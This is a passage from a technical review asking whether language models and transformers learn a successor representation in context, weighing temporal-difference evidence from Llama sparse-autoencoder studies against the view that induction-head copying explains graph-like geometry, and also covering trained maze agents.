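### How M compares with one-step transitions

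To separate the two possibilities, Demircan and colleagues ran two simple learners on the same walks. One learned M by TD, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.05, averaging its error over all the transitions so far. The other learned P by counting transitions. At every step, each learner's row for the current node has 15 numbers, one per node, so each node has a series of values over a walk. The researchers correlated every series with every latent that varied, kept the highest correlation for each node and averaged those correlations.

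The correlation peaked at 0.62 for M and 0.49 for P, and it was higher for M throughout the model. The gap was much wider for the error signals, where correlations reached 0.60 with the TD errors used to learn M but only 0.18 with surprise, the improbability of each outcome under the learned P.

Picking the best of many correlations inflates the result, since some latent will fit by luck. This is less serious here because there were only a few dozen latents, and the same selection applied to both learners, so it can't by itself explain why M did better. M also did better when the researchers repeated the comparison with centred kernel alignment, which measures similarity between whole sets of vectors and doesn't involve choosing a latent.

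The learners' settings are a bigger concern. With γ = 0.99, a fully learned row of M sums to 100. At a learning rate of 0.05, a table that starts at zero can't reach a row sum above about 18 in 400 steps. Its entries therefore tend to grow throughout the walk, whereas each row of P sums to 1 as soon as the learner has counted one transition from that node. A latent that tracked only position in the prompt could correlate with this growing M and not with P. Similarly, the TD error for M includes the term 1ₛ, which marks the current node, while surprise has no such term. A latent that encoded only the current node would therefore match part of the TD error. Both points make the gaps hard to interpret, though neither shows that the match with M is spurious. P is also not the closest alternative to M, since several simpler matrices share M's eigenvectors.

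The autoencoders are also open to doubt. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are specific to each task and can't be used to look for the same variables elsewhere. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one large autoencoder for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, only 30% of the features were shared across starts, though Demircan and colleagues used a type of autoencoder that was more stable in that study. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that autoencoders often get similar quality scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes another baseline, in which parts of the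 autoencoder stay random.

A comparison with an untrained Llama would be valuable in this task, but Demircan and colleagues report none. Attention with random weights still mixes information from earlier tokens, and in this graph the most recent tokens mostly come from the current community. Some resemblance to M might therefore appear without any learning. A simple record of recent cues also explained more of the human reaction-time data than M did.

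The correlations hold in more than one family of models. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the graph analyses on Google's Gemma-2-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. Both developed the community structure, and their latents also matched M better than P.

### Switching off one latent

The ablation is the researchers' main evidence that Llama uses this structure. In block 64 they found the latent that correlated most strongly with the TD error for M and set it to zero. Next-word accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. Random guessing among the 15 words would score 6.7%, so the change removed about 30% of Llama's advantage over guessing. In the following blocks, the latents correlated less with M, and in block 65 the three communities were no longer clearly separated. The correlation with TD errors, however, recovered quickly, which suggests that the model carries that signal in more than one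 place.

The researchers also switched off unrelated latents as a control for the reward tasks, but they describe no such control for the graph. Switching off a latent also replaces the residual vector with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, and the 24.3% baseline is the same figure they give for the unmodified model. Some of the drop may therefore come from the reconstruction rather than the missing latent.

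Next-word accuracy is also an awkward measure of whether a model uses M, because the best prediction depends only on P. If removing a latent makes this prediction worse, the latent carries information useful for the next step, such as the identity of the current node or its neighbours, but it may or may not also help to build M.

### Two tasks with rewards

If Llama uses TD errors to learn M, it might use them to learn values as well. Demircan and colleagues first tested this in a two-step game. Llama chose Left or Right to reach one of two states, "apple" or "orange", and then chose again to receive points. It played 100 separate runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each run. The 70-billion-weight model did clearly better than chance and often found the best pair of choices. The 8-billion-weight version stayed roughly at chance, so the researchers set it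 aside. They suggest that the ability emerges with scale, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-2.5-72B played the game less well than Llama 70B despite being slightly larger.

The researchers then fitted simple learning models to Llama's choices. Q-learning, which uses TD errors to learn the value of each action, fitted better than a version that considered only immediate rewards (negative log-likelihood of 2,729 against 2,864, where lower is better). A latent in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with Q-learning's TD errors. When the researchers switched this latent off, Llama earned fewer points and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the latent in that block with the weakest correlation didn't make Llama's choices look less like Q-learning.

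In the second task, Llama predicted the next moves of 50 Q-learning agents from records of their earlier moves. Each agent was finding its way to a goal in a 5 by 5 grid. Llama predicted better when the prompt gave the true rewards than when it gave the same moves with random rewards. Four latents from later blocks each correlated with the agents' TD errors at 0.75 or higher. Ablating these latents made the predictions much worse, while ablating unrelated latents in the same blocks had little effect.

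A reviewer suggested that Llama might simply favour whatever actions appeared in the best episode so far. In the small grid, where every episode started in the same place, this rule made nearly the same predictions as Llama. The researchers therefore used a 7 by 7 grid with random starting positions. There the rule did no better than chance, but Llama still learned to predict the agents' moves.

*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this extends to ordinary use. The researchers gave six language models their own earlier attempts at coding problems, each labelled with its score. One of the models also attempted science tasks in a text-based world. Performance improved as attempts accumulated, but it improved almost as much when the researchers reversed, randomised or removed the scores. With a fixed set of earlier attempts, true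 scores beat reversed scores, random scores and no attempts at all in only 14 of 360 combinations of problem and model.

Kwon and colleagues also measured how much including an attempt in the prompt raised the probability that a model would repeat it. Adding or changing scores moved this probability in the direction reinforcement learning predicts, but the largest shift was only about 14% of the effect of including the attempt. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%. Attempts with shuffled lines were about as useful as intact ones. The researchers conclude that the models mostly imitate what is in the prompt.

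The two sets of results are compatible. A model asked for a program has already learned what programs look like, whereas the words "Left" and "Right" give no clue to which one earns more points. The open-weight models that Kwon and colleagues tested had between 4 and 9 billion weights, about the size at which Llama failed the two-step game. They tested no model known to have more than 100 billion, and their study included no graph task. Because the random walk had no rewards, the finding doesn't count directly against M. But it does weaken the reward tasks as evidence that models generally use TD learning, and it makes imitation a more plausible explanation for the graph results too.

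*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) also reports TD-like signals, in models solving mathematics problems. Probes could predict whether a model would reach the right answer from less than 1% of the numbers in a layer's activations. Setting 1% of one layer's numbers to zero cut a Qwen model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 37.0%, while removing the same share at random had no such effect. A separate set of numbers tracked sudden changes in the chance of success. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary, partly because the numbers they removed may simply have been unusually large. The signals also concern only success on the current problem, whereas M would require a prediction for every state.

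### Temporal difference learning in a forward pass

Llama's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, so any TD learning must happen in its activations as they pass from one layer to the next. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) proved that a simplified transformer can learn by TD in this way. The transformer uses linear attention, which omits the softmax that normally turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

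The transformer must estimate the value of one state, the query, from a record of transitions and rewards under a fixed policy. The estimate is a weighted sum of the state's features, w·φ(s). The prompt is a table with one column per observed transition. The column for a step from s to s′ contains φ(s), then γφ(s′), then the reward. A final column contains the query's features, with zeros below them.

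Wang and colleagues chose weights that let each layer write only to the bottom row, which starts out holding the rewards. If every value estimate is zero, the TD error of a transition is just its reward, so the bottom row already contains the correct TD errors. Each layer then does the following:

1. For every column, attention compares the features in that column with the starting state of each transition in the prompt.
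2. It weights each transition's TD error by the result and averages over the transitions.
3. It adjusts the bottom entry of the column by this average.

In a transition's column, the adjustment turns the old TD error into the one that would remain after a TD update to w. In the query's column, the bottom entry becomes minus the query's updated value, and the output flips the sign. The vector w never appears anywhere in the network, but each layer has exactly the same effect as the update

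w ← w + (α/n) Σ [ R + γw·φ(s′) − w·φ(s) ] φ(s)

where the sum runs over the n transitions in the prompt and α is a step size.

For example, suppose the prompt contains one walk along the chain from A to B to C, with a reward of 10 at C. Suppose also that each state has its own feature, γ = 0.9, and α is set so that each update is a full step.

| Layer | TD errors at A, B and C before the layer | Values of A, B and C after the layer |
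|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 10 |
| 2 | 0, 9, 0 | 0, 9, 10 |
| 3 | 8.1, 0, 0 | 8.1, 9, 10 |

An agent learning by TD would need three walks to get these values, while the transformer needs one walk and three layers. If the reward at C were 1, the values would be 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which are the entries in the column of M for C. The same mechanism could therefore compute M, but only one column at a time. To get all of M from an unrewarded walk over 15 nodes, a network would need to run 15 copies of the mechanism in parallel, each treating a different node as the goal.

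The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer from random weights on 4,000 randomly generated chains. The learned weights closely matched the construction, apart from their scale. The researchers had also worked out weights for a different method, residual gradient, but training didn't produce those. TD learning did not emerge in the forward pass when the transitions or the features were the same in every task.

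The experiment partly built in TD, because the training signal was the TD error of the transformer's value estimates. The result is still surprising, because this signal did not require the layers to carry out TD updates of their own. But the network was trained to predict discounted long-run reward, and Llama was not. The prompt also placed each state next to its successor with the discount already applied, whereas a language model processing "cake, horse, gift" has to form those pairs itself. The theory of why training finds these weights is also incomplete. For a single layer, Wang and colleagues proved that the average training update preserves a certain family of weights, which includes weights that carry out TD, but they did not prove that training reaches that family.

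Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, removed the least realistic simplification by showing that a transformer with ordinary softmax attention can also carry out a form of TD. They also showed that the required weights are among the best possible for one training objective. Their proof that the estimates converge as layers are added requires each state to attend almost entirely to its own earlier occurrences. At γ = 0.9, these must receive more than 95% of the attention, and longer horizons require an even larger share.

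### From evaluating a policy to improving one

A reinforcement learning agent has to choose better actions as well as estimate values under a fixed policy. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, show that a single block with linear attention can carry out updates for two standard methods that do both. SARSA learns the values of actions by TD and mostly picks the action with the highest value. Actor-critic methods learn values and a separate policy, and use TD errors to adjust both. The block takes in a short trajectory and the agent's current parameters, and outputs updated parameters. The agent uses these to collect a new trajectory, and the cycle repeats.

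Liang and Lai trained their transformers on 5,000 random environments with nine states and four actions each. The learned weights had the predicted structure, and on 100 new environments the transformers performed almost exactly as well as the algorithms they had learned. Their SARSA transformer also found the shortest safe path around a cliff in a grid unlike its training environments. Liang and Lai prove that training converges to the right weights at an exponential rate if it starts close enough to them. Single-head versions with softmax attention did not match the original algorithms. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) studies the corresponding question for Q-learning.

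These transformers received more direct guidance in training than the one that Wang and colleagues trained. At every step, the training procedure computed the update that SARSA or actor-critic would make and penalised the transformer for any difference from it. The result shows that attention is well suited to such updates, but the transformers were explicitly trained to reproduce them. None of these theoretical results covers models trained to predict the next token of text, so Demircan and colleagues' claim about Llama still rests on their correlations and ablations.

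The results on policy improvement are also weaker evidence about M than about TD errors. An agent that improves its policy after every trajectory needs values for a policy that keeps changing. It can learn those values directly from rewards, whereas a stored M would describe its previous policy.

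## The case that the graph-like geometry comes from copying neighbouring tokens

In a random walk on a graph, each word is a neighbour of the word before it. A network that only copied and blended adjacent words would therefore pick up much of the graph's shape without predicting visits five or ten steps ahead. This copying explanation is the main alternative to the view that language models build M in context. Researchers have mostly debated it using Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads each and is a smaller relative of the model that Demircan and colleagues studied.

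### A grid of words in the residual stream

The disputed finding comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 by 4 grid and gave Llama a long random walk over it. For each word, they averaged the residual-stream vectors from its appearances among the last 50 tokens. They then plotted the 16 averages in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

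With enough context, words that were neighbours on the grid sat next to each other in the plot, and lines drawn between them formed a grid slightly squashed towards the edges. The plots also reproduced a ring and a hexagonal lattice. The words' existing meanings could interfere. When the researchers shuffled the days of the week around a ring, the first two components kept the ordinary order of the week, and the shuffled ring appeared only in the third and fourth.

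To measure the effect, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours have similar vectors:

E = Σ A(i, j) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, the sum runs over all pairs of words, and A(i, j) is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose "apple", "bird" and "milk" lie in a row and their vectors are single numbers. The sum counts each of the two links twice, so the energy is 4 if the values are 0, 1 and 2, and 10 if they are 0, 2 and 1. A network could reach zero energy by giving every word the same vector, but Llama's energy never reached zero. The curves also looked similar, though noisier, after the researchers standardised the vectors to rule that solution out.

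The energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Accuracy here is the total probability that Llama gave to valid next words. Park and colleagues take this order as a sign that Llama first reorganises its representations to match the graph and then uses them to predict. They also prove that if representations minimise the energy without collapsing, their first two principal components are the two smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. In Llama the match was close for the grid, with cosine similarities of 0.950 and 0.954 (1 would be perfect), and looser for the hexagonal lattice, at about 0.75.

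"ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations" did consider copying. Its simplest copier gets a word right once that word has appeared before. If each token is equally likely to be any of n words, the chance that a given word has appeared after l tokens is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ, which passes 98% within 100 tokens on a grid of 25 words. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly and then quickly, with a turning point that came later on larger graphs. A copier that needed two earlier appearances didn't fit either. But this doesn't rule out copying, because Llama was slower than both copiers, and a real copying circuit may well need several examples of a transition before it recalls it reliably. The timing of the energy minimum is also weak evidence against copying, because more context could lower the energy and raise accuracy through separate mechanisms.

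### Two kinds of attention head

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that there are separate routes and that both use the induction heads described by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. These heads appear during training at about the same time as a sharp drop in loss. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) note in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that people widely cite this timing as evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning in general.

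An induction circuit combines two kinds of head. Suppose a walk contains "apple bird" and later returns to "apple":

1. At "bird", a previous-token head attends to the position just before and copies information about "apple" into the vector for "bird".
2. At the second "apple", an induction head looks for earlier positions whose vectors carry that information. It finds "bird" and raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

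The walk moves only between neighbours, so every word the circuit retrieves is a valid next step. Once several words have followed "apple", the circuit can divide the probability among them without needing a map of the grid.

Arditi tested whether Llama relies on this circuit. To find its heads, Arditi gave the model 32 random tokens followed by the same 32, and scored each of the 1,024 heads on how strongly it attended to the preceding token, or to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. Arditi then set the outputs of the top-scoring heads to zero and measured accuracy on 16 walks of 1,400 tokens over the original grid.

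| Heads set to zero | Accuracy | Grid in the two-dimensional plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not shown |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | Not shown |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | Not shown |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Lost |

A word on this grid has three neighbours on average, so spreading the probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.19. Accuracy was lower without the induction heads but kept rising as the context grew, whereas it levelled off without the previous-token heads.

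The most informative ablation is that of the 32 induction heads, which removed most of Llama's advantage over guessing but left the grid intact. A grid-shaped geometry is therefore not enough for good predictions. The geometry may still contribute to them, because none of these ablations removes the grid without also damaging the copying circuit. Ablating the previous-token heads removes the grid, but it also removes the information that induction heads rely on.

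Arditi also suggests that the grid comes from a previous-token head, which adds information about the preceding word to the current word's vector. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so the vector for "apple", averaged over many appearances, becomes a mixture of "apple" and its neighbours. In a toy model, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector of 4,096 numbers, which appeared as a shapeless cloud when plotted. A single step of adding the neighbours' average to each word's vector then produced a clear 4 by 4 grid. Llama's individual activations showed traces of the same mixing. For example, when "math" came straight after "plane", its vector tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

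Arditi acknowledges that the toy model leaves out a good deal. A real attention head transforms the vector it copies, and a single head can't pass on all of it. Llama also has many layers that further change the result. It is harder to explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, since previous-token heads are active from the start of a sequence. The experiments also cover only one grid and one task, in which a model can predict well just by recalling pairs of words. The prompts that Demircan and colleagues used would need an extra step of mixing, because the token before each word is a comma.

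### Neighbour averaging as the start of M

A network that mixed neighbours once, as the toy model does, would compute a successor representation cut off after one step. If the 16 random vectors are the rows of a matrix E, multiplying E by P replaces each row with the average of its neighbours' rows. One round of mixing adds that average to the original row, which turns E into (I + P)E. If the random vectors serve as features, the words' successor features are ME. Keeping only the first two terms of the series for M, I + γP, and setting γ to 1 also gives (I + P)E.

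The plots can't show whether the network did more than mix each word's vector with its neighbours' once. That single round of mixing, I + P, has the same eigenvectors as M and multiplies each by 1 + λ, where λ is its eigenvalue under P, so it also favours the smooth ones, though less strongly than M does. In a ring of ten words with random starting vectors, the two smoothest non-constant patterns account for about 22% of the variation between words before any mixing. One round of mixing raises their share to about 60%, and the full M with γ = 0.9 raises it to about 82%. In both cases these patterns become the first two principal components, and the plot shows a ring.

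A previous-token head brings in the word that came before, whereas P and M describe what comes after. This difference doesn't matter on a graph with two-way links, because a long random walk arrives at a word from each neighbour equally often and leaves for each equally often. On the one-way chain from A to B to C, previous-token mixing would put A into the vector for B, but B's row of M contains C, not A. The grids and rings that Park and colleagues used have only two-way links, so a match with M on those graphs could equally be a match with a record of past words.

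### Whether depth supplies the later terms

If each of Llama's 32 layers mixed a word with its neighbours, information could travel much further than one step. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) work out the consequences in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They assume that attention in every layer combines four patterns, in which a word attends to earlier appearances of itself, to appearances of its neighbours, to all words equally, or to the first token of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, these patterns accounted for more than 70% of the attention connections. The last two patterns add the same vector to every word, so principal component analysis removes their contribution when it subtracts the mean.

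What remains in each layer is a times the word's own vector plus b times its neighbours' average. Two such layers give

(aI + bP)² = a²I + 2abP + b²P²

so depth does add higher powers of P, one more with each layer. (Writing P here is exact for a ring. On other graphs, Yang and colleagues use a matrix that gives frequent neighbours more weight.) But M is a particular sum of those powers, in which each weight is γ times the one before, and stacked averaging doesn't produce those weights. The table compares M with three ways of mixing. Its last column gives the strength of the smoothest non-constant pattern on a ring of ten words, relative to the next smoothest.

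| Process | I | P | P² | P³ | Smoothest pattern relative to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, adding the neighbours' average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 32 layers, each adding 2.8% of the neighbours' average | 1 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 1.6 |
| Ten layers, each averaging a word equally with its neighbours | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 25 |
| M with γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 2.7 |

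In the second row, each layer adds a little to the existing vector, as layers do in a residual stream. The first-step weight matches that of M, but the later weights shrink much faster than M's. In the third row, each layer replaces the old vector. The largest weight, about 0.25, is on P⁵, and almost nothing of the word's own identity remains.

Yang and colleagues prove that in the limit of long contexts and many layers, the smoothest patterns dominate and all the others become negligible by comparison. But in M, every pattern keeps a fixed share set by 1/(1 − γλ), however accurately a network computes M. Their theory therefore supports a many-step version of the copying account more than a successor representation. A transformer could produce M in a similar way if each layer passed on only what the previous layer had added, multiplied by γ, while the residual stream kept the running total.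 Fang and colleagues' recurrent network computes M by adding its original input again on every pass. But the smoothing theory gives no reason to expect such an arrangement.

Demircan and colleagues found that Llama's activations matched M better than P. Smoothing over several steps would spread information about a word to its neighbours' neighbours, which P alone doesn't do. The smoothed activations might well resemble M more than P without being either.

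The theory also explains some details that the one-round toy model does not. Within each layer, a word's vector settles towards a fixed value as the context grows, but the bound on its distance from that value halves only when the context becomes four times as long. That could be why the grid takes so long to appear. Energy falls without reaching zero because the rough patterns fade while the smooth ones persist or grow. Yang and colleagues found that in Llama, total energy fell from layer to layer while the energy in the two leading patterns rose.

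Park and colleagues attributed the squashed edges of the grid to the walk visiting outer words less often. Yang and colleagues instead attribute them to attention weighting neighbours by how often each has appeared. A word on the edge of the 4 by 4 grid, next to a corner, has neighbours with two, three and four links. A random walk visits words in proportion to their number of links, so this word's average would give its neighbours weights of 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9 instead of a third each, and its vector would move inwards.

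In a further test, they replaced 1% of the steps in the walk with jumps to random words. Given enough context, Llama's predictions stopped including invalid steps. Yang and colleagues had predicted this because random jumps add only rough patterns. However, a copying circuit that favoured frequent transitions might also ignore rare errors.

The proof makes some large simplifications. It takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't explain why training would produce them. The main version leaves out residual connections and normalisation, and the proof holds only if the other parts of each layer don't distort the smooth patterns too much. In a network of finite depth, the weights on the powers of P could be quite different from those in any row of the table.

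### Erasing or moving the geometry

If the grid is purely a by-product of copying, removing it while leaving the attention heads alone should not lower accuracy. Ransome (2026) tested this in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, using ten walks over one fixed arrangement of words. Three directions in the residual stream captured 93.3% of the variation in the leading components across the walks. Erasing them lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while erasing three random directions had no effect.

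Ransome also switched off the top 32 "copy heads", which appear from the figures to be Arditi's previous-token heads. Accuracy fell to 28%, and also erasing the three directions lowered it to 20%, barely above chance. Ransome concludes that the heads are responsible for most of the model's accuracy and that the geometry is a significant part of how they produce it.

Park and colleagues had themselves found a partial effect when they shifted the last word's vector along the first two components to a different word's position in the plot. On the grid, Llama's top guess was a neighbour of that different word 57% of the time, compared with 17% when they left the vector alone. Shifting three components raised the figure to 68%. They describe the method as rudimentary.

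Both results count against the view that Llama does not use the geometry, but they are weaker evidence than they may seem. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain hardly any of Llama's activity, so erasing them is a weak control. A fairer comparison would erase three directions that carry as much variation as the grid does. The grid directions also help to identify words, because each word has its own place in the plot. Moving "apple" to the place of "sand" makes its vector more like that of "sand", and an induction head might then copy the words that followed "sand". This would change the prediction in the expected way even if Llama never used the plot as a map.

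Another of Ransome's observations fits the copying account well. The geometry occupied nearly the same directions from one walk to the next when the same words kept the same positions on the grid, but the directions barely overlapped when the same words changed positions. Ransome had expected the words alone to fix the directions. Neighbour mixing explains why they didn't, because what gets added to each word depends on its neighbours.

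Good next-word prediction is a narrow test of whether a model uses the geometry. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that the geometry had little effect on other tasks. However, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that worked examples increased its effect.

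### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to separate copying from inference about the graph by mixing walks over two graphs in one prompt. They built prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 100-token stretches of two walks, one over a 4 by 4 grid and one over a 16-word ring, and varied the share that came from each. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. They report that with equal shares and 1,400 tokens of context, the grid and the ring were both visible in the activations at once, in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that a circuit that only collected local transitions would have blended the two.

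Copying neighbouring tokens could keep the two graphs separate. Principal components are orthogonal by construction, so two structures that show up in different components must be orthogonal. If the words' positions on the two graphs are unrelated, a pattern that is smooth on the grid looks close to random on the ring. Averaging over transitions from both graphs would then weaken each graph's smooth patterns by roughly half, but both sets could still stand out from the rest. Kowalyshyn and colleagues judged the result from plots, with each graph's links drawn over the same points. They list measuring the angles between subspaces and the graphs' eigenvectors as a next step.

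They also found that Llama needed more context to learn the grid than the ring. They interpret this as a bias towards simpler structures, since the grid has 24 links and the ring has 16, and argue that copying heads would not have this bias. But each one-way transition appears about twice in 100 steps on the grid and about three times on the ring, so a copying circuit that improves with repetition could also learn the ring sooner.

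Their causal evidence comes from activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. They prepared 200 pairs of prompts, one from the grid and one from the ring, that ended on the same word. They ran the model on one prompt in each pair (the "corrupt" prompt), replaced the residual vector at its last position with the one from the other (the "clean" prompt), and measured how far the prediction moved towards the clean prompt's graph. A score of 0 means no movement and 1 means a complete switch. They separately examined valid next words whose link to the final word had never appeared in the corrupt prompt. A positive contrast for these words means the patched model favoured them.

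| Layer patched | Movement towards the clean graph | Contrast for links absent from the corrupt prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that the positive values in the last column show the model does more than replay transitions seen in the prompt. But the patched vector came from a run on the clean prompt, where a 1,400-token walk would almost certainly have included those links many times. Induction heads could have recalled the right words from that prompt, and the patch would then have carried their answer into the patched run. The near-complete switch at layer 30 is also unsurprising. The next-word prediction depends only on the last position's vector after the final layer, so patching that vector would give a score of exactly 1 whatever the mechanism.

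Steering is a more demanding test because it adds the same vector in every context. Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged activations over 1,000 training contexts for each graph, subtracted the ring average from the grid average, and added five times the difference to activations in new ring prompts. This recovered 0.449 of the contrast between the two graphs, compared with 0.019 for a random vector of the same length and −0.006 for a vector computed from shuffled labels. Subtracting the difference instead moved predictions the other way, though less strongly, to −0.192.

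So Llama's activations contain a general signal of which graph the prompt comes from, and the signal affects predictions. It is less clear what the signal represents. The grid walk visits central words more often than corner words, while the ring walk visits all words equally. If the words kept their positions from prompt to prompt, the steering vector might work partly by making the grid's central words more likely. Steering had much less effect on links that the prompt had not shown, where knowledge of the whole graph would help most.

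One measurement by Kowalyshyn and colleagues goes against the account they favour. They write that geometry and behaviour changed together, but their normalised Dirichlet energy, which should fall as the geometry comes to match the graph, rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens. The reported uncertainty is 0.076, so the safest reading is that the energy didn't clearly change. Independent random vectors on a 16-word ring would score about 1.07, and one full round of neighbour mixing would lower that to about 0.4. Llama's representations of neighbouring words were therefore somewhat more alike than chance, but further context didn't increase the similarity.

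### Transitions that never appeared

Recalling word pairs can't explain a correct prediction for a pair that wasn't in the prompt. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such pairs with Google's Gemma-2-27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. Each position on a hidden 4 by 4 grid stood for a category of four words, such as animals or food. The walk moved between neighbouring categories, and the prompt showed one randomly chosen word from each category it visited. The researchers kept certain pairs of words from neighbouring categories out of the prompt, then tested the model on those pairs.

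After a long context, Gemma still scored words from neighbouring categories above other words at these withheld transitions, though the gap was smaller than for transitions it had seen. Exact recall of pairs therefore can't be the whole explanation. A looser kind of copying is still possible, because the words within a category had similar meanings. A head that treated "cat" as a near match for "dog" could copy what had followed "dog". Hosseini and colleagues made no causal interventions that would distinguish this kind of copying from inference about the hidden grid.

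In another experiment, on a plain 6 by 6 grid, they inserted the test sequence once earlier in the prompt, and the scores barely changed. They take this as a sign that Gemma wasn't relying only on copying. But a walk of about 1,000 steps already covers each of the grid's 120 one-way transitions about eight times on average, so one more example would add little for a pair-copying circuit to use.

Induction heads can also do more than recall pairs. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "adaptive" heads that, when a token has had several different successors, learn to attend to the one from the right context. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) identifies two mechanisms by which induction heads smooth their estimates in transformers trained on Markov chains whose next token depends on several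 earlier ones. With such heads, a model could handle much richer sequences than a walk on a grid while still estimating only the next token, which is the information in P.

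## The case that agents trained across many mazes learn a map suited to the task instead

An agent in a maze has more reason to look far ahead than a language model predicting a random walk. The agent's best first step may depend on a reward ten moves away, whereas the language model can predict well by recalling pairs of words. In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a transformer on a family of mazes and worked out how it chose its moves. Their study is the closest match so far to this report's question, because the transformer is a sequence model trained on many related tasks with no loss on future visits. It learned a representation of the maze's geometry, but it chose actions using methods that don't need a table of expected visits.

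The network has three layers. It receives a record of exploration in a new maze and the agent's current state, and it is trained only to predict the best action from that state. Some mazes are 5 by 5 grids, and others are trees with up to 127 states. In a full binary tree of that size, two dead ends can be 12 moves apart. The network's weights stay fixed in a new maze, so it has to get the maze's details from the record.

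### Decision pretraining

This way of training is called decision pretraining. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. It works as follows:

1. Draw a task at random from the family, such as a room with a hidden goal.
2. Collect transitions in it, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The behaviour that produces them can be random.
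3. Pick a query state and label it with the action that the optimal policy for that task would take there.
4. Train the transformer to give the labelled action a high probability, given the transitions and the query state.

In one test, the agent had to find an unknown goal in a 10 by 10 room and received a reward of 1 only while it was there. Given a record of random behaviour that had earned an average of 1.1, the trained transformer averaged 61.5 on goals it hadn't seen in training. If the record contained a step onto the goal, the transformer went straight there. In another test, the record held only expert demonstrations of two tasks, and the transformer combined parts of them into a route that solved a third.

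Someone has to solve each training task before it can supply labels. The label "go left" may summarise a search through the whole maze, but the transformer receives only the answer. Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, make this explicit. In their formal account, the expert that supplies the labels can see the environment itself, while the transformer sees only the record D. They prove that, with enough capacity and data, the transformer learns to imitate the expert's average behaviour given that record:

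probability of action a in state s = E[ π*(a | s, maze) | D ]

Here π* is the optimal policy, and the average is over all the mazes that could have produced D, weighted by how likely each one is. If the record leaves two equally likely places for the reward, one to the left and one to the right, the transformer should give each direction a probability of a half. It could do this by planning a route in each possible maze and averaging the results, or by learning a shortcut from records to answers. The training loss would be the same either way.

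The labels don't have to be perfect. Lee and colleagues also took them from agents that had learned each task by ordinary reinforcement learning, and performance fell only slightly. Those agents, though, had already worked out how to act well in each task. Any successor representation in such a network would be emergent in the sense that the training loss doesn't include future visits. But the training signal carries much more information about distant rewards than next-word prediction does.

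Lee and colleagues prove that, for a slightly modified version of the method, a perfectly trained transformer behaves like posterior sampling. That algorithm draws one task at random from those that fit the record, in proportion to their probability, and acts optimally for it. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained networks do this in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. A posterior sampler should ignore the order of past observations when the order carries no information. Its action probabilities should also stay the same on average when it is given extra data simulated from its own predictions. The networks failed both tests, even when their decisions were almost as good as those of a true posterior sampler. Designing the networks to ignore order didn't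 fix the problem.

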